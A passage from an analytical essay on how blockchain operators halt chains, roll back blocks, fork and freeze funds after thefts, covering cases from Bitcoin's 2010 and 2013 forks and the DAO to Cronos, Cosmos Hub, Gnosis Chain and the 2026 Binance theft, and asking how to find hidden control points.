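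Only 21 of the 26 validators are active at a time. Even if the 19 included all five inactive ones, at least 14 active validators must have stopped, leaving at most seven. Hours later, the validators installed an update and restarted the chain. The fixed list of blocked addresses that Elem and Talmon describe dates from this response, so the halt gave the operators time to prepare a freeze.

Zak Cole, a blockchain engineer at the trading platform Slingshot Finance, found the speed alarming. He told Blockworks that "halting a chain should require a huge amount of coordination between disparate validators", and that users ideally would not know who the validators are. If a company can reach most of them with a few messages, so can a government or a blackmailer. The 19 agreed because someone they knew asked them to, and nothing in the code required it.

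BNB Chain was proud of the same speed, and pointed out that its validators had reached agreement across several time zones. The group was deliberately small, because a few dozen machines can process transactions faster than thousands can. Holders of the BNB token elect the validators. Transactions on BNB Chain cost a fraction of a cent when those on Ethereum cost dollars. Cole accepted that users were choosing performance over decentralization, but thought it was a poor tradeoff.

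Contacting validators separately is better than having a single switch, because each validator could refuse. How much better depends on whether they could refuse without consequences, which is hard to judge from outside. The halt affected applications holding $5.45 billion, nearly ten times what the attacker had taken.

### Cronos cancels two hours

Cronos went further than BNB Chain and rewrote its record. The exchange Crypto.com launched Cronos in 2021, and the two remain closely linked. On August 30, 2026, an attacker drove up the price of TONIC, a thinly traded token, about a hundredfold within minutes. The lending platform Tectonic accepted TONIC as collateral at the inflated price, and about ten minutes later the attacker borrowed $120.4 million against it. (Early reports of about $75 million were too low.)

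The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) summarizes the operators' account of what followed. The team noticed the attack after about 36 minutes. The validators halted the chain, went back to the last block before the exploit, and discarded the next 10,961 blocks. Those blocks covered 1 hour and 54 minutes, so more than an hour must have passed between the discovery and the halt.

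The delay allowed some of the money to leave the chain. Bitquery (2026), which traced the transfers, found that $8.3 million had crossed to Ethereum, with the last batch leaving 83 seconds before the halt. Cronos later put the total that left the chain at $9.19 million, replacing an early estimate of $6 million. The rollback reversed the other $111.2 million, about 92% of the money.

How long Cronos was offline depends on whether the outage ended when validators resumed producing blocks or when people could use the chain again. White describes an outage of almost 24 hours. In its restart notice, Cronos Network (2026) dates the first new block to 23:49 UTC on August 30, about 11 hours after the attack began and roughly nine hours after the halt. But it posted the notice the next day and warned that some applications, explorers and bridges would need longer, so the chain was probably unavailable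 to many users for most of a day.

Other businesses then had to correct their own records. Tatum's *cronos rolled back 10k blocks* describes how this affected a company that supplies blockchain data to software developers. Its stored data no longer matched the official chain, so its engineers had to replay everything from the restored block onward. A week later, Cronos was still working through differences with exchanges and bridges. Some may resemble Ben's duplicated tokens.

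White reports two complaints about the halt. The first was that Cronos had few validators and Crypto.com controlled many of them, so the halt confirmed how little independence they had. The second was that everyone had lost access because of an exploit of someone else's application. Cronos Network called the halt a "validator-consensus emergency action". That is accurate, but it doesn't address the first complaint, because consensus is easy to reach when one company runs many of the validators.

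The team said the rollback had been a hard decision, "weighing the finality users expect from a chain against the funds at risk". It argued that the alternative was to restart with the borrowed coins still under the attacker's control. But a year earlier, Sui's validators had frozen an attacker's account and later recovered the coins without canceling anyone else's transactions, so Cronos might have been able to restart with the attacker's addresses blocked.

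However, the rollback had a practical advantage over seizing the coins. The attacker had borrowed from nine markets at a false price, and other users may have traded or lost collateral as a result. Returning the whole chain to an earlier state repaired all of those accounts at once, while a seizure would have recovered the coins but left someone to work out who owed what. That might justify canceling two hours of transactions to reverse $111.2 million, but it would be a poor reason to cancel two days of them.

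A week after the Cronos rollback, someone withdrew nearly 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from the Liquid Network, a system linked to Bitcoin. According to White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, the operators stopped the network, disabled its connection to Bitcoin and asked exchanges to suspend deposits. Under a deal, the person responsible, who claimed to be a well-meaning security researcher, returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept about 600. The money might have come back anyway, but the halt made the stolen coins harder to sell while the two sides talked.

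### Cosmos Hub and the purchased vote

In September 2026, an attacker exploited Neutron, a blockchain connected to the Cosmos Hub, through a vote. Neutron had gone into maintenance mode in June, and its voting tokens were cheap. The attacker bought $20,199 worth of them and used them to pass a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover". Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) reports that the attacker committed the tokens only 12 minutes before voting closed, which left opponents almost no time to respond.

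The proposal gave the attacker control of Astroport and Drop, two applications on Neutron, and with it about $9.5 million. The attacker had won under the rules of a governance process, the slowest and supposedly most legitimate of the three kinds of authority, without anyone forging a signature or breaking into a contract.

Neutron soon paused, trapping about $5 million. But the attacker had already moved some of the proceeds to the Cosmos Hub and exchanged or held them as ATOM, the Hub's own token. The Hub's validators then halted their chain too, for 24 hours and 48 minutes, and moved the attacker's ATOM to a multi-signature wallet that a group of validator companies controlled. About $1.8 million had reached Ethereum before the halt, leaving the attacker with about 90 times what the votes had cost.

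Accounts differ on how much ATOM the validators moved. White gives 1.73 million, while Whale Alert gives 1.23 million and Toon 1.2 million, worth a little over $2.2 million. The smaller amount fits the other figures better, because adding it to the $5 million on Neutron, the $1.8 million on Ethereum and the $300,000 in transit gives a total of about $9.3 million. At the same price, 1.73 million ATOM would bring the total to more than $10 million, which is more than the attacker took.

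When the Hub announced the restart, it stressed that it "was not exploited" and that only assets from Neutron were affected. This was meant to reassure users, but it also makes the halt harder to defend, because everyone on the Hub lost access for a day over a bad vote on a neighboring chain. The $2.2 million works out to about $89,000 per hour of the halt, so the halt was worthwhile only if each hour offline cost the Hub's users less than that in total. By comparison, the Cronos halt made it possible to reverse about $12 million for each hour that the chain produced no blocks.

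With a narrower power, such as an editable list like Sui's, the validators could have frozen the attacker's ATOM while everyone else continued to use the chain. Communities sometimes reject such lists because they make censorship easier, which is a reasonable worry. But even without a list, validators with a third of the voting weight can still stop the whole chain, and those with two-thirds can restart it with new rules.

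### A halt with no thief

The Hub's validators stopped their chain again on November 30, 2026, this time to fix a flaw that nobody had exploited. CoinLab's *Cosmos Hub validators halt chain to patch a vulnerability* (2026) reports that the restart was planned for 11:00 UTC the next day and that the team said users' funds were safe.

Someone trying to send ATOM that night would have had the same experience as in September, but the validators had a much easier decision. They had no stolen coins to trace and no suspect whose account they might empty, and they could resume from the block where they had stopped. Users had to accept a delay, but nobody had to lose a transaction or a balance.

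Stopping the chain also protects it while a patch is being installed. Once developers publish the patch, an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then exploit it on networks that haven't updated yet. Disclosure had already gone badly elsewhere in the Cosmos ecosystem that August, when attackers exploited a bug in a software module shared by four blockchains. One of them, KiiChain, lost $9 million worth of its tokens, called the loss "avoidable", and blamed the way the module's developer, Cosmos Labs, had handled the disclosure.

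## Forks, and the right of dissenters to leave

When developers publish new rules for a blockchain, some operators may decline to install them. What happens to those operators depends on whether the new rules are stricter or looser than the old ones.

A soft fork makes the rules stricter, for example by barring transactions from a thief's address. Computers that haven't updated still accept the new blocks, because the old software allowed everything the new software allows. A hard fork permits something the old software rejects, such as moving coins without the owner's key.

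On chains with miners, the software follows whichever valid chain took the most computing work. A soft fork therefore needs only a majority of mining power. The majority's chain grows fastest, the old software accepts it, and miners who ignore the new rule lose their blocks. A majority isn't enough for a hard fork, because the old software rejects the first incompatible block and everything built on it, however many miners support it. To replace the old chain, the new one needs exchanges to accept deposits on it, developers to maintain it, and users to install its software. If enough people refuse, both chains continue, each with its own coin.

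### Two faults in Bitcoin

In August 2010 a single Bitcoin transaction created more than 184 billion coins, although the rules allow only 21 million. Its two payments added up to a number too large for the software to store, so the total wrapped around to a small one and passed the check. Developers published a version that rejected the transaction, and miners who installed it started a new branch. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013) reports that this branch overtook the old one 53 blocks later. The repair only made the rules stricter, so old software could also follow the new branch.

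The emergency of March 11, 2013 was an unintended hard fork. Version 0.8 of the Bitcoin software had replaced a database that could handle only a limited number of simultaneous changes. When an unusually large block exceeded that limit, version 0.8 accepted it, but many computers running older versions rejected it. About 60% of mining power was on the 0.8 side, according to *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013).

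In their public chat channel, the developers concluded that miners should go back to version 0.7, although the obvious remedy was to have everyone upgrade to 0.8. Version 0.8 could read both branches and would switch to the older one as soon as it had more work behind it, but version 0.7 would never accept the other branch. The split would therefore end within hours if miners downgraded, whereas staying on 0.8 would leave every merchant with old software on an abandoned branch until they upgraded.

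The developers agreed to return to version 0.7 about 40 minutes after they recognized the split, according to Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*. The operator of BTC Guild, a mining pool with 20% to 30% of all mining power, was in the developers' chat channel and wrote, "I can single handedly put 0.7 back to the majority hash power." BTC Guild and another pool, Slush, downgraded at their own expense. A few developers also had a key that let them send an alert to every copy of the software, which they used to tell miners to stop using 0.8. The abandoned branch contained 24 blocks, worth about $26,000 in mining rewards. One user spent $10,000 twice, apparently to see whether it would work.

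Princeton CITP concludes that centralized decisions saved Bitcoin that night. Thousands of small miners would each have waited for someone else to move first, and more people would have upgraded in the meantime. Vitalik Buterin, who wrote the Bitcoin Magazine report, thought Bitcoin would have carried on even if the developers had done nothing. That seems too optimistic, since many miners leave their machines unattended and a split lasting days would have given thieves time to spend coins twice. Buterin also asked what else such a small group could do, and whether it could "force double spends to reverse million-dollar thefts".

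Reversing a theft would have been a different kind of decision. Nobody had an honest claim to the 184 billion bitcoin, and in 2013 the payments on the abandoned branch also went through on the surviving one. Almost everyone wanted the same outcome, so the developers only had to work out how to reach it technically. A stolen coin usually moves in a transaction that the rules allow. To reverse it, someone has to decide who deserves the coin, and people can disagree about that even when they all understand the software.

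It can still be hard to tell a fault from a rule. Andresen notes that the old database limit had accidentally become one of the network's rules. In March the developers sided with the faulty version because too many people depended on it. They then spent months warning users to patch or upgrade, and in August a large block forced the remaining unpatched computers off the network.

### The DAO

Three years later Buterin was a leader of Ethereum, and the question about thefts had become practical. The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, had raised about $150 million, and its token holders were to vote on what to fund. Anyone who disagreed with the majority could call a function named "split" to move their share of the ether into a new "child DAO", and an attacker used this function to steal from the fund.

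The DAO's contract sent out a holder's ether before it reduced the holder's balance. On Ethereum, a payment to a contract can trigger that contract's own code, and the attacker's code called "split" again before the first call had finished. The balance had not yet been reduced, so the DAO paid repeatedly within one transaction. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, stressed that the flaw was in the DAO and that Ethereum itself was safe.

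The weakness was public before the attack. On June 12, 2016, Stephan Tual, the founder of the company that had written the DAO's framework, assured investors that it was not "putting any DAO funds at risk today", as CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions* reports. Five days later the attacker took 3.6 million ether, a third of the fund, worth about $53 million according to WithSecure (2016). Finextra reports that the price of ether fell from $21 to $15 within hours.

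The attacker could not spend the money yet, because nobody could withdraw from a child DAO for 27 days. SiliconANGLE (2016) describes this delay as a precaution against rapid withdrawals. It gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do without anyone having to freeze anything first.

The first plan was a soft fork. Miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of the DAO or its child DAOs, including child DAOs that honest investors had created. According to *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016), miners would vote by nudging the cap on each block's computation up or down. Supporters would push it down from 4.7 million units toward 3.14 million, and the freeze would begin if the cap was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000. Miners who didn't update their software would count as opposed, and users who didn't mine could not vote.

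The plan collapsed four days after the software came out. A miner could not tell whether a transaction would withdraw ether from the DAO without running it, and if it did, the miner had to discard it and got no fee. Anyone could therefore make miners run the longest program that fits in a block, end it with a forbidden withdrawal, and pay nothing. The researchers who spotted this published a warning on their blog, Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016). Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, confirmed the problem and suggested that miners vote the freeze down until someone found a better solution. (A list of barred senders avoids this trap, because a validator can check the sender before running anything. But the DAO would pay out to any address that called it correctly.)

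The remaining option was a hard fork, and Wilcke (2016) set out the plan in *To fork or not to fork* on July 15. At block 1,920,000, the new software would move all the ether in the DAO and its child DAOs to a recovery contract, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether. Wilcke wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, which paid for much of the network's development, nor "any other single entity" could decide whether to fork. Instead, a vote on the website Carbonvote, weighted by each voter's ether, would determine whether Geth, the foundation's Ethereum program, supported the fork by default.

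The count took place at block 1,894,000, only about a day after Wilcke's post. Holders of roughly 5% or 6% of all ether took part. According to Arvicco's *Let's keep the original censorship-resistant Ethereum going!* (2016), 19% of the vote was against the fork on the day of the announcement. The winning side represented about a twentieth of the currency, but it had much more influence than that, because anyone who installed the new version got the fork unless they added a setting to oppose it.

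The fork went ahead on July 20. The waiting period had ended six days earlier, but the ether was still there. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, put the amount moved at about 12 million ether, more than three times what the attacker had taken. The fork also moved the ether that volunteers had drained from the rest of the fund, using the same flaw, before other thieves could take it. It canceled no transactions, so it was a seizure rather than a rollback like the one on Cronos. About 85% of miners followed the new chain at first. Bitcoin Magazine's *Rejecting Today’s Hard Fork, the Ethereum Classic Project Continues* (2016) put the share well above 90% later that day. Those figures are weaker evidence of approval than they seem, since a miner earns more on the chain whose coin other people will buy.

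### "Who is to say what is right and wrong?"

Supporters of the fork thought that doing nothing was also a choice. One of them wrote in the forum thread *DAO hard-fork voting on ethpool & ethermine* that a group able to correct "a blatant wrong" but unwilling to do so is "implicitly rewarding the actions of theft". The writer added that Ethereum was young and already had several hard forks planned, and that people who wanted rules unlikely to change could use Bitcoin.

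The opponents published a declaration of independence (Ethereum Classic, 2016). They conceded that rescuing the DAO's investors "felt right" at first glance, but argued that Ethereum had advertised applications that run exactly as programmed, without third-party interference, and that people had relied on this. They added that one ether was no longer as good as another if a majority could move a person's ether because it disapproved of how that person got it. They also asked "who is to say what is right and wrong" in a global community with many laws and beliefs.

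The dissenters' principles allow forks that upgrade Ethereum or repair faults in it, but not forks that rescue a program running on top of it. This rule would allow Bitcoin's 2010 repair but not the DAO fork. The fork's supporters offered no rule as clear or predictable. But the dissenters' rule would also have let the thief keep $53 million, because the mistake was in the DAO's program rather than in Ethereum itself.

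Their complaints about procedure are harder to answer. The declaration accuses the foundation of calling the coin vote unofficial, then relying on it a day before deciding. Arvicco alleged that "special interests" inside the foundation were forcing a bailout through. Whether or not his allegation is fair, a one-day warning and a 5% turnout were a weak basis for moving 12 million ether.

A researcher writing on Hacking Distributed proposed avoiding the dispute by building "escape hatches" into contracts before anyone uses them, so that investors would agree to the remedy when they accepted the contract's other terms. Buterin's more modest advice on the day of the attack was that developers should avoid contracts holding more than about $10 million until they had better tools, except for tokens whose communities could easily agree to replace them.

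### Gnosis Chain and the vote that came second

Gnosis Chain carried out a similar fork in December 2025, after an attacker took about $128 million from Balancer across several chains. In November, validators on Gnosis Chain had adopted a soft fork that trapped $9.4 million of it. On December 12, Philippe Schommers, Gnosis's head of infrastructure, announced that returning the money would require a hard fork, which took effect on December 22. crypto.news' *Gnosis Chain activates hard fork to recover $9.4M frozen during Balancer exploit* reports that the coins went to an address controlled by GnosisDAO, the body through which holders of the GNO token vote.

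Elem and Talmon score this fork, like the DAO fork, as a complete success because it recovered all the funds that were still recoverable. These came to $9.4 million, about 7% of what the attacker had stolen.

It is less clear who approved the fork. Elem and Talmon describe it as authorized by the community, and Coinspeaker (2025) calls it "governance-approved", but neither gives a tally. The ordinary GnosisDAO procedure requires at least five days of discussion and then at least seven days of voting, according to Gnosis (2026), so it could hardly have fitted into the ten days between announcement and fork. Gnosis's list of recent key votes doesn't include one on the fork, and Gnosis also states that GnosisDAO does not directly control the chain. Validators seem to have given the approval that counted by installing the software, but they had a reason to install it whether or not they supported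 the fork. Schommers had warned that nodes which failed to follow the majority "will get penalized", as The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability* reports.

It is hard to tell from the number of Gnosis validators who upgraded how many agreed with the fork, because any who refused would lose part of their stake on the chain that nearly everyone else was using. Ethereum validators also lose stake when they are absent. A Bitcoin miner who refuses a fork, by contrast, can still sell its machines or point them at another chain.

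Schommers argued that the fork preserved the chain's immutability because it did not change the chain's history. Critics replied that the validators had changed who held the money, which is what people understand immutability to rule out. Ignas, a pseudonymous co-founder of the design studio Pink Brains, thought the argument came too late because the damage was "already done" in November.

Ignas had a point about the timing. By December nobody was seriously proposing to give the coins back to the thief, so voters had to choose between returning them to their owners and leaving them stuck forever. Voters will nearly always choose the first, so we can't infer from the result whether they would have approved the freeze. The DAO's contract already included a waiting period that kept either side from moving the money. On Gnosis Chain, a group of validators had to create the delay, and doing so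 largely decided the outcome.

A later vote can still usefully decide who gets the money and who looks after it in the meantime, which the people who froze it should not decide alone. It can also decide whether they keep the power to freeze funds. Several Gnosis forum users wanted something like this. One asked for "a strict framework that no one can deviate from", and another wanted a defined process for all similar cases before the fork went ahead. Schommers himself said that validators should eventually lose the ability to censor transactions. He also asked the community to discuss how to use "this power it still has when acting in concert", a question on which a vote could plausibly have gone more than one way.

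### When leaving is a real option

Defenders of forks also argue that a fork compels nobody. People who object can keep the old software, the old record and their old coins. A majority that abuses its power will lose users to the chain it left behind, and that risk should make it careful.

Ethereum Classic is the best evidence for this argument. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, confirmed that everyone who had ether before the fork now had the same amount on both chains, as ETH on the new one and ETC on the old, so dissenters could keep either without giving up the other. One exchange had agreed before the fork to trade ETC, and enough miners stayed to keep the old chain running.

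Dissenters who left still faced two problems. The first was that the two chains accepted the same signatures, so a payment on one could also work on the other. If Ana sent Ben 10 ETH, Ben could copy her signed message to the old chain and take 10 ETC as well. The dissenters blamed the developers for leaving out a protection against this, and said exchanges and thousands of users had lost coins as a result. Buterin recommended a contract that would separate a user's two balances, and suggested that Ethereum Classic end the problem with a hard fork of its own. The second problem was that the foundation's money and staff went to support ETH.

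A more recent attempt to leave failed almost at once. In August 2026 some Bitcoin users tried to impose BIP-110, a soft fork that would have limited data unrelated to payments, such as images, for one year. It needed support from 55% of blocks to take effect without a split, and The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026) reports that it got 2.53%. Its supporters' software began rejecting other miners' blocks anyway. Before the split, orangesurf (2026) had explained that a soft fork without majority mining power strands the people who enforce it, because they reject the main chain while everyone else continues on it.

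The dissenters' chain found two blocks while Bitcoin added 134, and then its only miner stopped, according to Murch (2026). Bitcoin adjusts its mining difficulty only once every 2,016 blocks, normally about two weeks. At the pace of those first two blocks, the dissenters would have waited more than two and a half years for mining to get easier. Ethereum Classic could expect the adjustment within hours, by Arvicco's estimate. Crowdfund Insider's *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal* observes that the proposal's supporters were free to fork and everyone else was free not to follow. But the right to leave puts little pressure on the majority when only a fortieth of the miners are interested.

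Bitcoin miners who object to a pool rather than to the rules can leave more easily, by moving their machines to another pool almost instantly. They did so several times in 2011 when a pool called Deepbit passed half of all mining power, and each time its share fell. This kind of exit works against a slow accumulation of power but is less useful in an emergency. In 2013, for example, BTC Guild was able to switch sides before most of its members had heard that anything was wrong.

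Many people can't choose which chain to follow. A customer whose coins are at an exchange gets whatever the exchange decides to credit, and some exchanges announced before the DAO fork that they would return only one of the two coins. A coin on an abandoned chain is also worth something only if somebody will buy it, whereas a copied AI model can be used even if nobody else uses it.

Stablecoins make leaving even harder. A fork would give Ana 1,000 USDT on each chain, but Tether has only one set of dollars to pay her with, so it would have to redeem the tokens on only one chain. Lending contracts on the other chain would then hold worthless collateral. A bridge's operators face the same choice, since the bridge can release each locked coin only once. Dissenters on Gnosis Chain could have kept their own copy of the record, but its bridged tokens would have been worthless unless the bridge's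 operators sided with the dissenters.

A fork can protect ether holders from a majority of validators much better than it can protect anyone from Tether. If Tether froze an account unjustly, users could copy the chain and remove the freeze, but Tether could refuse to redeem the tokens on the copy.

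## Hidden control points and how to find them

Anyone who buys USDT can find out beforehand that Tether may freeze it. The freeze function is in the token's public code, and issuers of such tokens generally reserve the right to use it in their terms. Sui's users had less warning. According to Bybit's *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025), Sui's validator software had included a list for denying transactions since April 2023, but the public learned about it only when validators used it against the Cetus thief two years later.

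A control point is a place in a system from which a person or small group can stop or alter what happens in it. Tether's control point is disclosed in the public account of the token. Sui's was hidden, meaning the public account left it out. People usually notice a hidden control point only when someone uses it. A latent control point doesn't work yet but would after a software change. For example, Aptos, a blockchain that shares Sui's programming language, had no function for blocking an address when the Cetus theft happened, but its developers added one within six weeks.

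A control point can be public and still go unnoticed. Sui's list sat for two years in code that anyone could read. Bybit's evidence about another chain, Harmony, is a page of Harmony's own instructions for validators. Someone setting up a validator might well have read it, but a prospective buyer of the coin almost certainly wouldn't have. Even a disclosed power can be overlooked. In *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026), a guide for businesses that hold stablecoins, the security company BlockSec complains that these businesses worry about stolen keys but give far less thought to the chance that the issuer will freeze their tokens.

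A simple test for hidden control points is to ask who could stop the system within an hour, and whether you could learn this from its public description. An hour is long enough for a few keyholders to contact each other and sign, but rarely long enough for developers to write a new rule and persuade hundreds of strangers to install it. Tether could stop USDT, and this is clear from USDT's public description. In early 2025, Sui's validators could probably have stopped the network, but you probably couldn't have learned this from its public description.

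### Reading the code of 166 blockchains

The Cetus freeze prompted Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, to look for the same power elsewhere. Its security lab examined 166 blockchains. Most did not mention freezing in their public documentation, so the researchers had to read the code. According to Bybit (2025), an AI tool searched for anything that could blacklist addresses, filter transactions or change settings, and people then checked each case. Yellow's *Crypto’s Uncomfortable Truth* adds that the tool used one of Anthropic's Claude models and flagged dozens of possible cases. Some were false alarms, such as features for individual users that gave nobody power over the chain.

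Bybit confirmed working freeze functions on 16 chains, just under a tenth of the total. It judged that another 19 could add one with relatively minor changes.

Five of the 16 chains, including BNB Chain and VeChain, write the list of blocked addresses into their software. Ten, including Sui, Aptos and Linea, keep it in a settings file on the operators' machines. The last, HECO, a chain linked to the exchange Huobi, stores its list in a smart contract. An administrator can add an address there with one transaction, and the validators' software picks it up without a restart.

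These arrangements also differ in who can see the list of blocked addresses. Anyone can look up BNB Chain's list, but Sui's is in files on the validators' own computers, so the public can know that the power exists without knowing whom it affects.

Bybit had its own reasons to care about the subject. Thieves stole about $1.5 billion from it in February 2025, and Tether, Circle and others froze only about $43 million of that, so it might welcome more chains that can freeze funds. It also competes with Binance, whose affiliated chain is on the list. Still, Bybit published links to the relevant code for 15 of the 16 chains and an excerpt for the other, so readers can check the count.

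Bybit counts Waves and Linea alike, although filters on the two chains differ in power. The file it cites for Waves is a test of the pool where transactions wait before they enter a block. If other operators don't use the same filter, filtering a transaction from that pool only delays it. A similar filter on Linea can block a transaction, because Linea has only one sequencer.

VeChain rejected the finding. Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues* quotes the company calling the report "clickbait" and maintaining that its source code "categorically" has no built-in ability to freeze. VeChain says that after a $6.6 million theft in 2019, the community approved a one-time block list and the destruction of 727 million tokens. But it also acknowledges that its software contains checks that let validators reject transactions once a community vote activates those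 checks. The two sides therefore mostly agree about the code but disagree about whether a mechanism that requires a vote counts as a freeze function. It should count, because the mechanism is already in the software, though a user would also want to know about the vote.

### What a code search misses

People checked the cases that Bybit's tool flagged, which removes false positives but can't find chains the tool missed. The tool also searches only for freeze functions, so it misses other ways to intervene. When BNB Chain halted in 2022, its operators contacted the validators one by one. The control point was a list of people who would answer their messages, which no code repository contains. Cronos is in neither of Bybit's groups, yet its validators canceled almost two hours of everyone's transactions in 2026.

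The group of 19 has a different weakness. Bybit sorted chains by how much code would have to change, but what a chain can do in an emergency depends more on who can change the code and how fast. Arbitrum was one of the 19, and within a year its Security Council had seized coins twice, after the Kelp attack and after the Binance theft. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the second seizure, which used a temporary contract upgrade like the first. The power was latent because it needed new software, but the council could install that software the same night. Arbitrum's constitution had disclosed the council's emergency powers, so a latent control point isn't necessarily hidden.

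The Cosmos Hub was another of the 19. Bybit noted that chains built with Cosmos software have a list of blocked accounts, meant for the chain's own internal accounts, and that using it to block a thief would take a hard fork and a little extra code. In September 2026, the Hub's validators stopped their chain and moved an attacker's coins in about a day.

But if any possible software change counts as a control point, every blockchain has one. Yellow, for example, includes Ethereum in its list of the 16 chains because developers could publish a special fork to freeze an account, though Bybit's list leaves Ethereum out. Armin Reiter of A31 Labs argues in Protos that any chain can add a freeze, so chains differ in whether their validators and miners would accept it. A useful description of a latent power would therefore state how many people have to agree to the change and how long it would take.

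### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, an attacker used valid signatures to empty Binance's internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* attributes the theft to a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. Part of the money was in dollar tokens, which their issuers could freeze, and much of the rest was in coins that have no issuer. The theft therefore allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of asset, since the thief, victim and night were the same for both.

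The times below come from TRM Labs, as reported by Novaknown, and count from the main sweep of the wallets at about 20:24 UTC.

| Who acted | What they stopped | Minutes after the main sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | $971 million in USDT | 37 |
| Circle | $823 million in USDC | 40 |
| Ripple | $40.5 million in RLUSD, its dollar token | 97 |
| World Liberty Financial | $27.8 million in USD1, its dollar token | 106 |
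| Arbitrum's Security Council | About $30 million in ether and ARB | 224 |
| Nobody | About $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin | – |

Tether and Circle stopped about $1.8 billion in 40 minutes. Accounts differ slightly on the timing. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) puts the first freezes 13 minutes later than TRM Labs does, while Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026) reports that the two companies froze more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm. All three accounts put the first freezes at under an hour.

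Ripple provides the clearest comparison because it could freeze the stolen RLUSD but not the $296 million worth of stolen XRP, which has no freeze function. Ripple also took nearly an hour longer than Circle to act. By then the thief had sold 48 million RLUSD, more than Ripple froze, which shows that a company can pass the test of being able to act within an hour and still act too late.

The experiment was imperfect because the thief could move money from one group to the other, and some of the $2.4 billion had been freezable an hour earlier. According to Chainalysis, the attacker raced to convert stablecoins, putting $500 million of them into a wallet set up to exchange them. Over nearly 20 minutes, that wallet turned $325 million into $285 million worth of ether. Another wallet deposited 60 million USDT on Aave and borrowed ether against it. Together, the two wallets obtained about 142,000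 ether, equal to a third of what the attacker later held.

The thief gave up about 12% of the money on that exchange. *Binance’s $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) interprets this loss as the price of getting beyond an issuer's reach. That is probably part of the reason, but anyone who sells $325 million of something in 20 minutes should expect a bad price, so fear of a freeze can't explain the whole 12%.

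The theft from Bybit the year before supports the same conclusion about issuers. Almost all of what Bybit lost was ether, and its allies froze about 3% of it. By TRM Labs' count, companies and Arbitrum's council froze 42% of what Binance lost. Novaknown attributes the difference to the mix of stolen coins rather than to a better response, and the table supports this, since nearly all the frozen funds were stablecoins.

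Token issuers can also freeze the funds of people who have stolen nothing. In *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, Daodu (2026) warns that not all the wallets targeted that night belonged to thieves, and that an issuer could freeze the wallet of an ordinary holder who receives tainted tokens. Binance's customers faced a more basic control point, the exchange itself. No issuer can freeze bitcoin, but customers who kept theirs at Binance could not withdraw it because the exchange had halted withdrawals.

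### Balancer's expired pause

The November 2025 attack on Balancer allows a similar comparison, between pools that had the same flaw but differed in age. Balancer's team could pause the newer pools but not the older ones, whose pause windows had expired. Anyone applying the one-hour test to Balancer therefore needed to know when each pool had launched.

The expiry put the old contracts beyond anyone's control, but it did less to put the money out of reach. Once the attacker started moving the stolen coins, people at other layers intervened, including StakeWise's committee and the operators of Sonic and Gnosis Chain. Elem and Talmon also list the Berachain network, which halted altogether.

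A careful user could thus have read an old pool's code and correctly concluded that nobody could pause it, but wrongly assumed that nobody could intervene. Removing a control point from one layer left the decision to intervene to whoever controlled the other layers. Those people had made no promises to Balancer's users about when they would act, and most could act only after the money had left the pools.

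Sonic's freeze also shows why emergency powers need testing. The attacker got around it, and GoPlus Security, quoted by Protos, found that it covered only Sonic's own coin and not other tokens at the same address. Sonic appears in neither of Bybit's groups, although it used its freeze shortly before Bybit announced its results. Bybit may not have scanned Sonic. Either way, a list of control points starts to go out of date once published.

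### THORChain's divided vote

THORChain is a network for exchanging coins between blockchains, such as ether for bitcoin, without going through a company. Its node operators can vote to halt trading in a particular coin. After the Bybit theft in February 2025, the thief had a large amount of ether to convert, and THORChain was an obvious place to do it.

The operators halted ether trading three times, then reopened it by a vote of 19 to 18. The other 53 of the 90 nodes recorded no position.

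The 19 nodes that carried the vote were about a fifth of the network. If one of them had switched sides, the result would have been 19 to 18 for keeping trading closed. The 53 nodes that didn't vote can't be assigned to either side without guessing. Some may have objected to the vote itself, some may have wanted the trading fees, and others may have preferred not to leave a record of having helped or hindered a thief.

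The word "could" makes the one-hour test hard to apply. THORChain's operators stopped ether trading, so a control point existed, but they could not agree to keep it stopped. The halt function therefore gave less protection from theft than its existence suggested, though someone who heard only that trading continued might have concluded that the network had no such function.

The halt also stopped everyone's ether trades to stop one person's, which may help explain the opposition. Bybit's report later listed THORChain among the 19 chains that could add an address freeze, a narrower power that would have let other traders continue. The vote might still have gone the same way, because some operators might object more to singling out an account than to closing a market.

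Thieves still use THORChain. According to 品傳媒, the Binance thief exchanged about 80% of the stolen SOL, the Solana blockchain's coin, for bitcoin through the network to avoid a freeze.

### Does an intervention prove that a system was never decentralized?

After a freeze or a halt, critics often argue that if the operators could stop a thief, the system was centralized all along and the intervention merely exposed it. Yellow reports that some of Sui's users called its freeze a "betrayal of decentralized ideals".

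The argument refutes a promise that nobody can override the rules, because one override disproves it. It is weaker against the more modest claim that many independent people run the system, because independent people can agree, and most will agree that a thief should not keep $162 million. In 2013, Bitcoin's developers and miners coordinated within an hour or so, although nobody could have ordered them to.

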